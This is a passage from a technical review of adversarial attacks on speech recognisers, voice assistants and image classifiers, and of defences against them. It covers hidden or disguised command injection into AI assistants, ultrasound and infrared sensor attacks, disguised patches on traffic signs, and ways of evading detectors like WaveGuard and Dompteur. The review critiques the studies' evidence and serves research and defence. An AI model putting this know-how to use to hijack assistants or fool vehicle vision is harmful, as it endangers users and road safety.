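the distance between the altered recording and the original as it would sound with that room's echo. The echo itself costs the attacker nothing.

The researchers compared this method with two that add a perturbation in the usual way. The first limits the largest change to any sample, and the second penalises the perturbation's overall size.

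| Method | SNR, speech | PESQ, speech | STOI, speech | SNR, other sounds | SNR, music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added, largest change limited | 9.87 dB | 1.18 | 0.77 | 12.77 dB | 14.71 dB |
| Added, overall size penalised | 22.15 dB | 2.23 | 0.90 | 25.30 dB | 27.16 dB |
| Echo-like | 29.27 dB | 3.16 | 0.92 | 28.61 dB | 30.05 dB |

For speech, the echo-like method's error amplitude is less than half that of the better additive method. But the researchers compared the additive versions with the original recording and the echo-like version with a recording that already had echo.

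This greatly affects SNR. If echo adds a tenth of the original's power, the SNR against the original is about 10 dB even without an attack. The 29.27 dB figure therefore measures how closely the result resembles an echoed recording. That is a sensible test of a disguise, since a listener without the original may take the echo for granted, but it doesn't show that people would notice the change less than added noise at 22 dB.

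With a PESQ of 3.16, the audio may also have audible defects besides the echo. The adversarial speech in *TransferBreaker* scored 3.0 and had a faint hiss between words. The AudioHijack experiments included no human listeners, so nobody knows how people would judge the audio.

The comparison also leaves out perturbations hidden below the masking threshold. Chen, Wang and colleagues excluded them because simple filtering removes them, but that weakness against defences is unrelated to how they sound. The comparison gives no success rates for the three methods either, so the better sound could have come with lower or higher effectiveness.

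The researchers measured the success rates on audio files and report no playback through a loudspeaker. For three commercial voice agents, they sent the recordings over the internet, and the rates ranged from 14% to 98% depending on the agent and the response. A real room would add a second echo to the artificial one and change the pattern the attack depends on. Qin's masked attack, also built for files only, never worked in simulated rooms, and resembling echo doesn't necessarily make an attack work any better in a room with real echo.

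AudioHijack also worked more often when it altered more of a recording, though this gives a listener more to notice. In a ten-minute recording, it succeeded 58% of the time when it altered 15 seconds and 89% of the time when it altered 30.

### Ringtones and car horns that change a transcript

In *GhostPrefix*, Liu, Innuganti and Yan (2026) built sounds of about one to three seconds that play just before someone speaks or during a pause, and played them through a loudspeaker. In one version of the attack, the speech recogniser puts a phrase of the attacker's choice in front of the speaker's words. In the other, the attacker's sentence replaces the speaker's words entirely.

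Many newer speech recognisers generate a transcript piece by piece, with each piece depending on the ones before, and also determine where it ends. A short burst of sound can therefore affect much more than the nearby words. A burst at the beginning can influence the whole transcript or end it early.

The researchers shaped the sounds to resemble a phone notification for use indoors and a car horn for use outdoors or in a vehicle. The search limits how far the sound can depart from its template. It also uses expectation over transformation, with 271 measured room responses, random pauses, random frequency limits and added noise.

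Over the air, the attack added the chosen phrase in 91.5% of attempts on average and replaced the transcript in 89.5%. Adding a phrase left the rest of the transcript almost unchanged, with a word error rate of about 2%. In a car at 40 to 50 mph, success rates fell to between 73% and 83%. In the indoor tests, the loudspeaker was only 20 cm from the microphone for added phrases and 10 cm for replaced transcripts, so the results don't show whether a notification sound from across the room would work.

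Twenty people then rated the adversarial sounds online, along with genuine everyday sounds. The instructions described all the clips as normal recordings and didn't mention an attack. In the table, a 5 for naturalness means most natural, and a 5 for unusualness means most unusual.

| Sound | SNR relative to its template | Naturalness | Unusualness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built for Whisper-base | 12.6 dB | 2.9 | 2.8 |
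| Built for Omnilingual | 17.7 dB | 2.6 | 3.4 |
| Built for Whisper-turbo | 25.1 dB | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Genuine everyday sounds | Not applicable | 4.1 | 1.7 |

Liu, Innuganti and Yan conclude that the sounds can plausibly blend into everyday settings, because the ratings did not reach "clearly artificial". This conclusion is generous, since 3 on the naturalness scale meant "neutral / unsure" and 2 meant "mostly artificial", so all three averages fall on the artificial side of neutral. The listeners had no reason to be suspicious and still rated these sounds at least 1.2 points lower than real ones.

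The test was also stricter than everyday life because participants wore headphones in a quiet place and were asked whether anything seemed artificial. Someone who hears a single odd chime in a busy office may dismiss it.

The order of the sounds by SNR was the reverse of their order by listeners' naturalness ratings, with the sounds closest to their templates by SNR rated least natural. The ratings varied widely and there are only three averages, so the reversal could be chance, but higher SNR clearly didn't correspond to more convincing sounds here.

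In one demonstration, the researchers ran Zoom's transcription alongside the recogniser under attack. Zoom's transcript didn't contain the injected phrase. The researchers take this as confirmation that people wouldn't notice the sound, but it shows only that the attack didn't work on a different recogniser.

A shorter sound would be less noticeable, but it would also work less often. In tests on audio files with undisguised sounds, one-second sounds added the phrase to Whisper-base transcripts 98.7% of the time, compared with 45.5% for half-second sounds and 0.2% for quarter-second sounds. The loudspeaker tests used only disguised sounds, so it is unknown how much the disguise itself weakens the attack.

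### Noticing a voice without understanding it

An attacker can also leave a voice plainly audible and rely on people not understanding it. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Piggybacking on Perception*, tested this on AI assistants that carry out spoken requests. They played their own commands while a user was talking. They altered ordinary speech in ways they expected to confuse people more than the assistant, rather than optimising a perturbation against any model.

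They first mixed the commands with users' requests in audio files and gave the files to 11 models. A language model helped judge whether each assistant had followed the attacker's command. These are the average success rates for the audible methods:

| Alteration of the spoken command | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Broken into pulses | 75.5% |
| Foreign language | 72.4% |
| Dialect | 56.2% |
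| Noise-like texture | 49.0% |
| Change of speed | 42.3% |
| Scrambled frequencies | 33.0% |
| Inverted frequencies | 7.6% |
| Whispering | 5.8% |

Translating the command leaves the speech clear to a model trained on that language. Whispering it or inverting its frequencies makes it harder for people to follow, but apparently also removes much of the information the model uses.

Twenty volunteers from the researchers' laboratory then used a smartphone assistant, indoors and outdoors, while attacks took place. They didn't know when an attack would come or what form it would take. The study recorded separately whether they noticed anything odd and whether they understood the command. They often noticed distorted commands such as the pulses. With dialect, foreign speech and changed speed, they might notice a voice but not understand the command. *Piggybacking on Perception* presents the rates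 as a chart, so it is hard to determine how much more often volunteers noticed these attacks than understood them.

The volunteers made 600 judgments, 30 each, and every trial contained an attack. The study therefore can't show how often people would have reported something odd during a normal conversation. The volunteers may also have been more alert than ordinary users. On the other hand, a foreign-language command is hidden only from people who don't speak the language, so a study with listeners who did would have given a very different result.

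A user who asks for the weather and gets no answer has reason to be suspicious, even if the background noise seemed ordinary. Without an attack, the assistants carried out the user's request 76% of the time. During an attack, the average fell to 25%, and it often dropped below 20% when the attacker's command overlapped more than three-quarters of the user's speech.

### Patches that pass for pictures, graffiti or borders

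*Seeing Isn't Believing* (Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to turn an existing picture into an adversarial patch. One penalty keeps the patch's pixels close to the original picture's. Another compares the two using features from a separate image classifier, which should preserve the picture's general appearance. The rest of the objective makes the classifier under attack give the chosen label.

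The abstract reports success rates consistently above 99%, but the detailed results depend heavily on the patch's size and placement. The table covers two networks tested on digital images. "Guided" placement puts the patch on the region that a separate network identifies as most important.

| Network | Patch size | Guided | Centre | Random position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2% of the image | 97.8% | 4.8% | 5.0% |
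| ResNet-50 | 8% of the image | 99.98% | 50.5% | 8.7% |
| ViT-B/32 | 2% of the image | 33.4% | 98.0% | 22.3% |
| ViT-B/32 | 8% of the image | 99.9% | 83.9% | 27.6% |

With the smaller patch on ViT-B/32, guided placement did far worse than placing the patch at the centre. At random positions, all of these patches worked less than a third of the time. This dependence on position limits the disguise, because a patch that looks like an ordinary sticker may still seem odd if it covers the most recognisable part of an object.

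Kazoom and colleagues also tested a classifier on the patches alone. With guided placement, the classifier gave the larger patches the attacker's label more than 99% of the time. If people would also recognise the target object in the patch, the classifier's label is not entirely wrong, since a photograph that contains a realistic picture of a toaster does, in a sense, show a toaster.

A patch can look realistic without fitting its surroundings. *The Outline of Deception* points out that earlier generated patches could pass for graffiti but often didn't match the traffic sign beneath them, and tended to cover the number or symbol that drivers look at. Its attack uses a narrow band along the sign's edge that takes up less than 10% of the image on average.

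The search penalises the band if its average colour differs too much from that of its surroundings, measured as distance (ΔE) in the LAB colour space. On the cited scale, a ΔE below 1 is invisible, 2 to 10 is slight, and 10 to 49 is clearly noticeable. The penalty starts only above 12, so the attack allows a noticeable difference, because a stricter limit would have lowered the success rate. Further penalties make the band's texture and level of detail resemble the surroundings, since two areas with the same average colour can still look different.

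On digital images, the attack's best success rates against four sign classifiers were between 80% and 92%. The researchers printed examples on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 to 1.5 metres away. The prints fooled the classifier they were built for in 78.3% of photographs and the other three in 43% to 52%. The researchers printed only examples that had already worked as digital images, so a random selection would probably have done worse. Success fell with distance. Widening the band made the attack more effective but covered more of the sign.

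They measured stealth with formulas and left a study with people for later. One of their measures, structural similarity (SSIM), compares local patterns of brightness and contrast, and a score of 1 means that two images are identical. The edge band scored 0.929, and noise spread over the whole image scored 0.783. A conventional, openly visible patch scored highest of all the methods, at 0.959, because it covered only about 3.5% of the image. An SSIM score averaged over a whole picture stays high when a change covers a small area, even if the change is garish, and it doesn't measure whether a patch looks as if it belongs there.

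### Hiding a patch instead of disguising it

Dutta and Zhang (2025), in *IAP*, tried to make patches that people wouldn't see at all. They look for a place that affects the classifier's decision and has enough texture to hide changes. They then alter the brightness of the pixels while trying to keep their basic colour, and penalise changes more heavily in smooth areas.

They compared it with four other methods, using patches that covered 14% of the image. SSIM here is measured only over the patch area, so a patch doesn't score higher just for being small.

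| Method | Success, ResNet-50 | SSIM, ResNet-50 | Success, Swin Base | SSIM, Swin Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Patch, unrestricted | 99.1% | 0.01 | 97.9% | 0.003 |
| LaVAN, unrestricted | 100% | 0.01 | 100% | 0.004 |
| GDPA, generated and blended in | 93.7% | 0.35 | 85.1% | 0.36 |
| Pixel changes limited to 16 steps | 97.8% | 0.79 | 70.5% | 0.80 |
| IAP | 99.5% | 0.94 | 99.4% | 0.97 |

On Swin Base, the four older methods show the expected trade-off, with success falling from 98% or more for the unrestricted patches to 85% for the blended ones and 71% for those with limited pixel changes. IAP did better than the blended and limited patches on both success and imperceptibility. It can make large changes where texture hides them, which a fixed limit of 16 steps per pixel rules out. IAP still has a trade-off, since a heavier penalty on visible changes slightly lowered its success rate.

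Dutta and Zhang also tested the patches on 28 people with a background in machine learning, most of whom knew about adversarial examples. Each person saw 20 pairs of images, one clean and one altered, and could pick the altered image, answer that both were clean, or answer that both were altered. They correctly picked the image with the IAP patch 4.2% of the time, compared with 94.5% for the patches limited to 16 steps.

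This is strong evidence, because the viewers knew what to look for and had the clean image beside the altered one. The "both clean" option helped the attacker, though, because a viewer with a faint suspicion could still choose it. A forced choice between the two images would have revealed any slight ability to tell them apart.

The 94.5% figure is also striking. Kurakin and colleagues considered changes of 16 steps barely noticeable when spread over a whole image. The same changes are probably much easier to spot when confined to a square, because viewers can compare them with the clean pixels beside them.

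Printed IAP patches had an average success rate of 70%, even though the method does not account for printing. However, the viewing test used pairs of images rather than patches attached to real objects. A printed patch that imitates the texture beneath it has to line up with that texture and match its colour under changing light, and its edges may show. IAP therefore shows that a patch can be nearly invisible and highly effective in a digital image, but not whether one patch can be both on a real object.

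### Who judged the disguise, and where

The human tests differ in whether people knew about the attack and whether they met it in a realistic setting.

| Attack | Who judged it | Did they expect an attack? | What they heard or saw | Physical test of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AudioHijack | Nobody, only formulas | Not applicable | Not applicable | None reported |
| GhostPrefix | 20 listeners | No | Clips over headphones | Loudspeaker, 10 to 20 cm away indoors |
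| Commands during conversation | 20 volunteers | They didn't know when or in what form | Live attacks | The same live sessions |
| Edge patches on signs | Nobody, only formulas | Not applicable | Not applicable | A4 prints, photographed |
| IAP | 28 viewers | Yes | Pairs of images | Printed patches |

Only the study of commands during conversation had people judge the attack as it happened. The others tested how people perceived the attack under different conditions from those used to test how well it worked. A loudspeaker can make a notification sound harsher, and a printer can make a hidden patch stand out, so combining the perception and effectiveness results may make an attack look better than it is.

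Whether people believe the disguise can also depend on the setting. A car horn that seems ordinary beside a road would be alarming in a library, and a phone notification becomes suspicious if it keeps interrupting the same speaker. The conversation study tested volunteers indoors and outdoors but doesn't compare their answers between the two. The other studies with human judges tested people's reactions in only one kind of setting.

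People have longer to examine a patch than a sound. A sound is over in a second or two, and a listener who wonders about it usually can't hear it again. *The Outline of Deception* notes that a patch on a traffic sign has to be there before the target vehicle arrives and may stay for weeks. Thousands of people may pass it in that time, and only one of them needs to report it.

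## Signals that sensors pick up and people do not

Many microphones and cameras detect ultrasound, infrared light and very fast flicker, which people don't perceive. Attacks that use these signals need no disguise, and the signals can be extremely strong. In one ultrasound experiment, the sound level 10 cm from the loudspeaker was 125 dB, which would be close to painful at audible frequencies.

### How a microphone turns ultrasound into speech

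A microphone and its amplifier should be linear, meaning that the output is proportional to the input. At ultrasonic frequencies they are not quite linear, and an input s produces roughly

output = A₁ · s + A₂ · s²,

where A₂ is small. Roy, Shen and colleagues (2018), in *Inaudible Voice Commands*, explain the effect of the squared term with two tones, at 38,000 and 40,000 Hz. Nobody can hear either one. But squaring their sum multiplies the tones together, which creates a new tone at the difference between their frequencies, 2,000 Hz. The microphone has a filter that removes ultrasound, but it comes after the squaring, so the 2,000 Hz tone stays in the recording.

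The same thing happens with speech. If the strength of an ultrasonic tone follows the waveform v of a spoken command, the audible part of the squared term is

(A₂ / 2) · (1 + 2v + v²).

The 2v term is the command itself. The 1 is a constant and makes no sound, and the v² term is a distorted by-product that is usually too weak to matter.

*DolphinAttack* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2017) used this effect on 16 kinds of device, including phones, a smart speaker and a car, and succeeded on nearly all of them. The maximum attack distance varied from 2 cm to 1.75 m, even among phones with the same voice assistant, because it depends mainly on the microphone and its circuits.

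These commands exploit a flaw in the microphone. The recogniser correctly transcribes the recording it receives, so they are not adversarial perturbations. The results show that a strong signal can reach a recogniser without people hearing it, but not that a delicate perturbation would still work if delivered the same way.

Ordinary speech can be distorted a good deal and still be recognised. For the word "Hey", Zhang's group measured a mel-cepstral distance from the original of 3.1 after normal playback and 7.6 after ultrasound, both below the 8 they cite as the limit for recognisers. But Carlini and Wagner's perturbations failed after slight random noise. An attacker sending a perturbation by ultrasound would probably have to include the microphone's squared term among the transformations in the search.

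The VRIFLE attack is closer to a perturbation because it plays ultrasound while the user is speaking and interferes with the user's own command. Its range is 1.8 m, according to *A Portable and Stealthy Inaudible Voice Attack Based on Acoustic Metamaterials* (Ning, He and colleagues, 2025).

### More range makes the loudspeaker audible

Because the command comes from a squared term, it fades quickly with distance. In open space, doubling the distance halves the amplitude of the ultrasound, which cuts the recovered command to a quarter. To reach twice as far, the attacker needs twice the amplitude, or four times the power, and even more in practice because air absorbs ultrasound much more than it absorbs speech.

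Loudspeakers have a squared term too, so at high power the loudspeaker itself turns some of the ultrasound into a copy of the command that people nearby can hear. Doubling the amplitude makes this leak four times as strong, an increase of 12 dB, for at most twice the range. The trade-off between robustness and perceptibility therefore applies here too, because making the attack work from farther away also makes it easier to hear.

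| | Transmitter | Range | Audible leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | One loudspeaker | Up to 1.65 m from an Amazon Echo | Almost none at low power |
| Song and Mittal, *Inaudible Voice Commands* (2017) | Ultrasonic loudspeaker | 3 m from a phone (100% success), 2 m from an Echo (80%) | Partly audible, according to Roy's group |
| Roy and colleagues | 61 loudspeakers, 6 watts | 7.3 m on average for waking the assistant half the time, 9.1 m at most | 5 to 10 dB below the hearing threshold |
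| Ning and colleagues | 12 loudspeakers, battery-powered | 8.85 m on average (76% success) | Faint sounds within 0.5 m for a few of 42 listeners |

Roy's group reduced the leak by dividing the signal among many loudspeakers. A loudspeaker produces an audible copy of the command when it plays both the steady ultrasonic tone and the speech-carrying ultrasound. If separate loudspeakers play them, only the v² by-product leaks, and the command forms inside the microphone, where the two signals combine.

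To make v² inaudible as well, the researchers split the speech into narrow frequency bands and played them through different loudspeakers. This weakens the leak and concentrates it below about 50 Hz, where human hearing is poor. They chose the bands to keep the total leak as far as possible below the hearing threshold in quiet. Without the split, the leak was almost 5 dB above that threshold. The comparison relies on a standard hearing curve, so it is weaker evidence than a listening test at the full 6 watts would be.

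Ning's group put a 3D-printed structure in front of their loudspeakers that blocks most audible sound and concentrates the ultrasound into a beam. Without it, the same loudspeakers reached only 2.72 m on average. The group tested 12 devices, including an iPhone 14 Pro and a fifth-generation Echo Dot. The listeners were 8 to 30 years old and stood in a very quiet room, which makes this a fairly strict test of audibility.

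Both designs improve the trade-off, since they gain range without a matching increase in audible sound. But air is slightly non-linear too, so a powerful enough beam becomes audible on its way to the target even if the loudspeaker is perfectly linear. *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2019) lists this as an open obstacle to longer range. Ning's group still had some leakage of this kind, within a beam about 12° wide.

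### Flicker that becomes stripes

Most phone cameras have a rolling shutter, which exposes the rows of a picture one after another. If a lamp flickers quickly enough, different rows record different amounts of light and the picture has stripes. The eye averages the flicker and sees steady light.

Sayles, Hooda and colleagues (2020), in *Invisible Perturbations*, used coloured LEDs to create stripes that make an image classifier give a chosen label. This is a true adversarial perturbation, since the model misreads an object that people recognise easily. The brightness of row y is

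I(y) = I_ambient + I_lamp · g(y),

where I_ambient is the picture in the surrounding light alone, I_lamp is the contribution of the lamp at full power, and g(y) is the lamp's average brightness, from 0 to 1, while that row is exposed. The search has no perturbation budget because the flicker is invisible at any strength. It does use EOT, with random viewpoints, colour errors and starting times, since the attacker can't know when the camera will take the picture.

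Exposure time sets the main limit. The phone in the experiment read a new row about every 10 microseconds. At an exposure of 1/2000 of a second, each row averages the light over the time the camera takes to read 50 rows. At 1/250 of a second, that time covers 400 rows, about an eighth of the picture, so all but the widest stripes blur away.

The attack made the classifier label a coffee mug as "perfume" in 84% of 167 photographs taken at an exposure of 1/2000 of a second and 72% of 194 taken at 1/750. The photographs covered a range of angles and distances. The attack stopped working at exposures longer than 1/250 of a second.

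Stripes are also a very restricted pattern, so the attack could not produce many target labels. Sayles's group chose targets that the classifier already tended towards, but the success rate in simulations still ranged from 99% for getting a mug classified as perfume to 35% for getting a rifle classified as binoculars.

The attack works best when the LEDs supply a large share of the light. The researchers could not use EOT to find a signal that worked across widely varying light levels, so they computed a separate one for each level. They expect the attack to be practical mainly indoors or in low light. But cameras on automatic settings usually lengthen the exposure in dim light, which removes the stripes. A brighter lamp would help with both problems, but people can see a bright lamp even if they can't see it flicker.

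### Infrared light on traffic signs

Camera sensors respond to some infrared light. Most cameras have a filter to block it, but some cars use cameras without one to see better at night. In *Invisible Reflections*, Sato, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2024) shone an infrared laser at traffic signs from beside the road. A camera without the filter records the reflection as a purple or orange spot, and the software misreads the sign or misses it. The researchers counted any wrong result as a success.

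A search optimised the spot's position, diameter and power. In indoor tests on stop signs, the optimised spots fooled all four recognition systems every time. Spots in random positions never fooled three of the systems and fooled the fourth 20% of the time. The effect therefore depends not just on dazzling the camera but on fitting the spot to the model, as with other adversarial perturbations.

Outdoors, the power needed depended on the surrounding light. At night, at about 120 lux, attacking a stop sign took 45 milliwatts from 3 metres away. By day, at 982 lux, it took 226 milliwatts from 1.5 metres, though against a different classifier. The researchers then drove a camera towards the signs from 12 metres away. At 13 km/h, the fastest speed they tried, the attack succeeded in 85% to 100% of video frames at night and 80% to 100% by day, depending on the sign and classifier.

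A level of 982 lux is dim for daytime, when direct sun can reach about 100,000 lux. Sato's group expect that strong sunshine would defeat the attack unless the laser exceeded 500 milliwatts, which would put it in the most hazardous laser class. They did not test this, for safety reasons.

In a separate test on a speed limit sign, 26 milliwatts of laser power was enough from up to 25 metres away, but the success rate fell to zero beyond that distance.

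The spots could also fail when the distance or the classifier changed. One optimised for a camera 6 metres from a stop sign fooled the detector YOLOv3 every time at that distance and never at 4, 5 or 7 metres. Spots built for one stop-sign classifier usually failed on classifiers with a different structure, while those for speed limit signs always transferred. Sato's group attribute the difference to the spot's lower contrast on red than on white.

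People can see some infrared light if it is intense enough. The main laser had a wavelength of 780 nanometres, at the edge of human vision, where an intense spot can look dim red. Attacks with lasers at 830 and 980 nanometres, which are harder to see, also succeeded every time indoors.

Researchers have recently tried to make infrared attacks more flexible. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) reports average success rates above 90% at almost all the camera positions tested, which simulated different places in a driving lane. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026) uses a fast-spinning row of infrared lights that draws a pattern in the air, so the attacker can change the pattern or switch it on only when needed. People can't see the pattern, but they could notice the spinning device.

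### What the attacker needs instead

An attacker using these signals need not worry much about how they look or sound, but needs special equipment and a clear path to the target. Roy's ultrasound attack failed when doors and windows were closed, and Ning's group report that walls, windows and curtains are still a serious obstacle. The range of Ning's device fell to 6.2 metres when the target phone was in the hand of someone walking, and to 4.1 metres in the worst case, when it was in the pocket of someone walking briskly.

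The equipment can reveal the attacker. Some earlier long-range ultrasound systems needed mains power and dozens of loudspeakers, and an infrared laser must be placed within sight of the sign. People may also notice the result, since a voice assistant often answers aloud or lights up the screen. Zhang's and Ning's groups both assume that nobody is using or watching the phone.

The attacker also has to know the sensor, but car makers seldom disclose whether their cameras have infrared filters. The four cameras in Sato's tests recorded the same laser in different colours, which made it harder to predict which wrong label would result. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* suggests that attacks may carry over to new cameras more easily, because common sensors have very similar sensitivity between 800 and 1,000 nanometres.

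These attacks are also unusually easy to block in principle, because each depends on one property of the sensor. An infrared filter stops the laser attack but worsens night vision, which is why the manufacturer left it out. A camera that exposes all rows at once records no stripes from flicker. A microphone that suppresses ultrasound before the squaring occurs removes the attacker's signal.

Software is a less reliable fix for devices already in use. Roy's group built a detector that looks for the faint low-frequency trace v² leaves in a recording. It caught 98% of attacks, and 97% of its alarms were correct. When Ning's group rebuilt the detector and tested it on nine phones, its success rate was above 90% on five and below 63.3% on the other four, including the iPhone 14 Pro.

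Microphones that resist ultrasound better have been slow to arrive. In 2017, Zhang's group found that the iPhone 6 Plus resisted it well, recognising none of their commands and responding to the wake phrase only from 2 cm away. But Ning's stronger transmitter worked on all four newer iPhones tested, from the iPhone 12 to the iPhone 14 Pro.

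## How defences force perturbations to become noticeable

An infrared filter works because it blocks light the camera doesn't need. Perturbations in ordinary sound or pictures share frequencies or colours with the real signal, so no filter can remove them all. But a defender can make the faint ones fail by altering each input before the model receives it. To survive this alteration, a perturbation usually has to be larger, which makes people more likely to notice it.

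### Deleting what people can't hear

*Dompteur* describes a speech recogniser that accepts some attacks will succeed but is meant to make them audible to people. Ordinary recognisers use sounds that people cannot hear, so attackers can hide perturbations in those sounds. Dompteur uses two filters to remove inaudible sounds before recognition.

The first filter uses the same kind of hearing model as the masked attacks. It calculates the masking threshold for each short frame of the recording and keeps only the components more than Φ decibels above it. With Φ = 0, it deletes only sounds the model treats as inaudible, while with Φ = 12 it also deletes faint but audible ones. The second filter keeps only frequencies from 200 to 7,000 Hz, which covers the human voice.

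The designers then retrained the Kaldi recogniser from scratch on filtered speech. Without retraining, filtering raised Kaldi's word error rate on normal speech from 5.90% to 8.74%, so Kaldi had been relying partly on sounds that people can't hear. The retrained version's error rate was 6.10% with Φ = 0 and 7.83% with Φ = 14. The second filter on its own slightly lowered the error rate, to 5.55%.

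The first filter can let an inaudible perturbation through because it compares the threshold with the whole sound at each frequency, not with the perturbation alone. Suppose the threshold is 40 dB, the speech is at 60 dB and the perturbation is at 35 dB. The combined sound is well above 40 dB, so the filter keeps all of it, including the perturbation. A higher Φ leaves fewer places where this can happen.

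### Attackers who know about the filters

An existing attack that hides its perturbation below the masking threshold never worked on Dompteur. Dompteur's designers then gave the attacker full knowledge of the system and included both filters in the search. They used 50 speech recordings of about five seconds each, with "send secret financial report" as the target phrase, and fed the resulting audio to the recogniser as files. For each recording, they ran the search with four step sizes and kept the successful result with the least noise.

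| System and attack | Successes out of 50 | Average segmental SNR of successes |
|---|---|---|
| Kaldi, no masking | 50 | 5.80 dB |
| Kaldi, masked | 37 | 8.71 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 0 | 50 | 3.36 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 6 | 46 | −4.71 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 9 | 27 | −7.14 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 12 | 2 | −15.62 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 14 | 0 | No successes |

The paper's main result is that Dompteur forces attackers to add 24.33 dB more noise on average. This figure compares 37 successful masked attacks on Kaldi with only two successful attacks on Dompteur at Φ = 12. The result for Φ = 6 is firmer evidence because the attack still worked on 46 recordings. The perturbation typically had about three times the power of the speech.

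With Φ = 14 the attack never worked, but Dompteur made about a third more errors on normal speech than unmodified Kaldi. Dompteur's designers recommend a Φ of at least 12 against an attacker this well informed, and acknowledge that attacks using other recordings or better searches might still succeed at 14.

Most of the extra noise seems to come from the masking filter. When the designers switched it off and narrowed the frequency band from 300–7,000 Hz to 300–3,000 Hz, successful attacks fell from 18 to 11 out of 20, but the segmental SNR hardly changed (7.8 and 7.3 dB). The attacker moved the perturbation into the remaining frequencies.

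All 50 attacks on music clips succeeded at Φ = 0, with an average segmental SNR of 26.35 dB, but only three succeeded at Φ = 12, with an average of 1.94 dB. The designers caution that music scores higher than speech on this measure because its loudness varies so much, and they found the music clips about as distorted as the speech.

A perturbation that also has to survive being played through a loudspeaker in a room is usually stronger to begin with. The designers therefore suggest that a smaller Φ, which reduces accuracy less, might be enough against over-the-air attacks, but they did not test this.

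### The listening test

To check that people could hear the difference, the designers recruited 355 participants online for a MUSHRA test with ratings from 0 to 100. The test used two clips each of speech, music and birdsong. Each clip came in six versions: the original, a deliberately noisier one, a masked attack on Kaldi, and attacks on Dompteur with Φ at 0, 6 and 12.

Which version people heard accounted for about 76% of the variation in their ratings, and the result held for both headphones and loudspeakers. Dompteur's designers conclude that it makes attacks clearly audible. The 76% figure is weaker support for this than it seems, because it includes the difference in ratings between the original and the deliberately noisy version, which would be large whatever the attacks sounded like. The conclusion is hard to doubt for Φ = 12, however, because the noise in the speech clips was far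 stronger than the speech.

The clips had to come from recordings on which all four attacks had worked. Only two speech recordings in the main experiment qualified, so the test probably used those two. For music and birdsong, the designers also chose the cleanest examples available at Φ = 12, which makes the test harder for Dompteur.

Listeners could compare each clip with the original and knew they were judging sound quality, so their ratings don't show how many people would become suspicious if they heard one noisy clip. The noise also did not have to sound like the attacker's command, whereas the designers' long-term aim is to force changes so large that a listener hears the command itself.

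### Training with noise at the limit of hearing

A defender can train the model to ignore inaudible sound instead of removing it. Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026) did this in *Psychoacoustically Aligned Latent Smoothing* for a voice assistant that listens and speaks at the same time. During training, they added random noise whose strength at each frequency followed the masking threshold. They also added noise to the model's internal representation of the sound and penalised the model when its response changed. The trained assistant runs without added noise.

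The attacker knew the defence and could use any perturbation up to the masking threshold. On an undefended assistant, the attack produced the attacker's chosen response in 91.7% of attempts, and in 46.3% of attempts over the air. The defence cut these rates to 8.3% and 4.7%. Training with random noise that was not shaped by the threshold left the first rate at 41.5%. The defence lowered the predicted quality of the assistant's speech by 2.3%.

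These attacks stopped at the threshold of audibility, so they don't show how much louder a perturbation would have to be to work again. The researchers also prove a guarantee for a slower version of the system, which combines its decisions on 1,000 noisy copies of the input. The guarantee covers only perturbations about 26 dB below the threshold, or a twentieth of the amplitude at that threshold.

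### Checking whether the transcript changes

Quiet perturbations are fragile, and a defender can also use this to detect them. *WaveGuard* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2021) transcribes each recording twice, once as received and once after a mild alteration. Normal speech should give nearly the same text both times. If the share of differing characters exceeds a limit, the system flags the recording as an attack.

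They tried five alterations. Three are simple: lowering the sampling rate and then restoring it, rounding the samples to 6 bits, and weakening very high and low frequencies. The other two discard most of the recording and rebuild it from a compact description. One keeps only the rough strength of each frequency band on the mel scale, which imitates human hearing. The other, linear predictive coding, keeps a simple model of the speaker's vocal tract.

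The measure of detection was the AUC (area under the curve), which here is the chance that a random adversarial clip's transcript changes more when altered than a random clean clip's. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Against Carlini and Wagner's attack and Qin's masked attack, every alteration scored at least 0.99.

Qin's room-robust attack was harder to disrupt, but the AUC was still 0.93 for rounding and 1.00 for the other four. In one example, rounding changed only the word "google" in "hey google cancel my medical appointment", to "de laggle", while changing the sampling rate turned the command into nonsense. Robustness to echo therefore only partly protects an attack against other transformations.

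An attacker who knows which alteration the defender uses can include it in the search for a perturbation, much as EOT includes simulated rooms. Hussain and colleagues ran this attack on DeepSpeech, raising the limit on the perturbation's amplitude until the detector failed.

| Defender's alteration | Perturbation's peak relative to the recording's | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| None | −45.3 dB | Not applicable |
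| Weakening high and low frequencies | −44.1 dB | 0.45 |
| Rounding | −36.7 dB | 0.11 |
| Changing the sampling rate | −32.7 dB | 0.31 |
| Linear predictive coding | −16.7 dB | 0.21 |
| Rebuilding from mel bands | −15.1 dB | 0.48 |

An AUC below 0.5 means the adversarial transcripts changed less than the clean ones. To evade the frequency filter, the attacker had to make the perturbation only about 1 dB louder, so the filter offers almost no protection against an attacker who knows about it. Evading the defence that rebuilds audio from mel bands took a 30 dB increase, which raised the perturbation's peak to more than a sixth of the recording's and should be plainly audible. When the perturbation was at −29.4 dB, a little louder than Carlini and Wagner's example of background noise in a quiet room, the two rebuilding methods still had AUCs of 0.97 and 0.94.

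Linear predictive coding uses random noise to rebuild the speech, and the researchers also gave the attacker an advantage in this test by supplying the exact noise the defender would use. If the defender drew new noise each time, the perturbation would have to work on average over many versions, which would probably make it louder still.

An adversarial perturbation that has been played aloud and recorded may not survive further changes to the audio. In *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (2025), full-strength noise reduction stopped every attack recorded on an iPhone, but the original audio files still worked 70% of the time. Weaker noise reduction did not stop the attacks. Small shifts in time also disabled the recorded attacks, until the researchers included such shifts in the search for perturbations.

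### Echo-like changes pass the test

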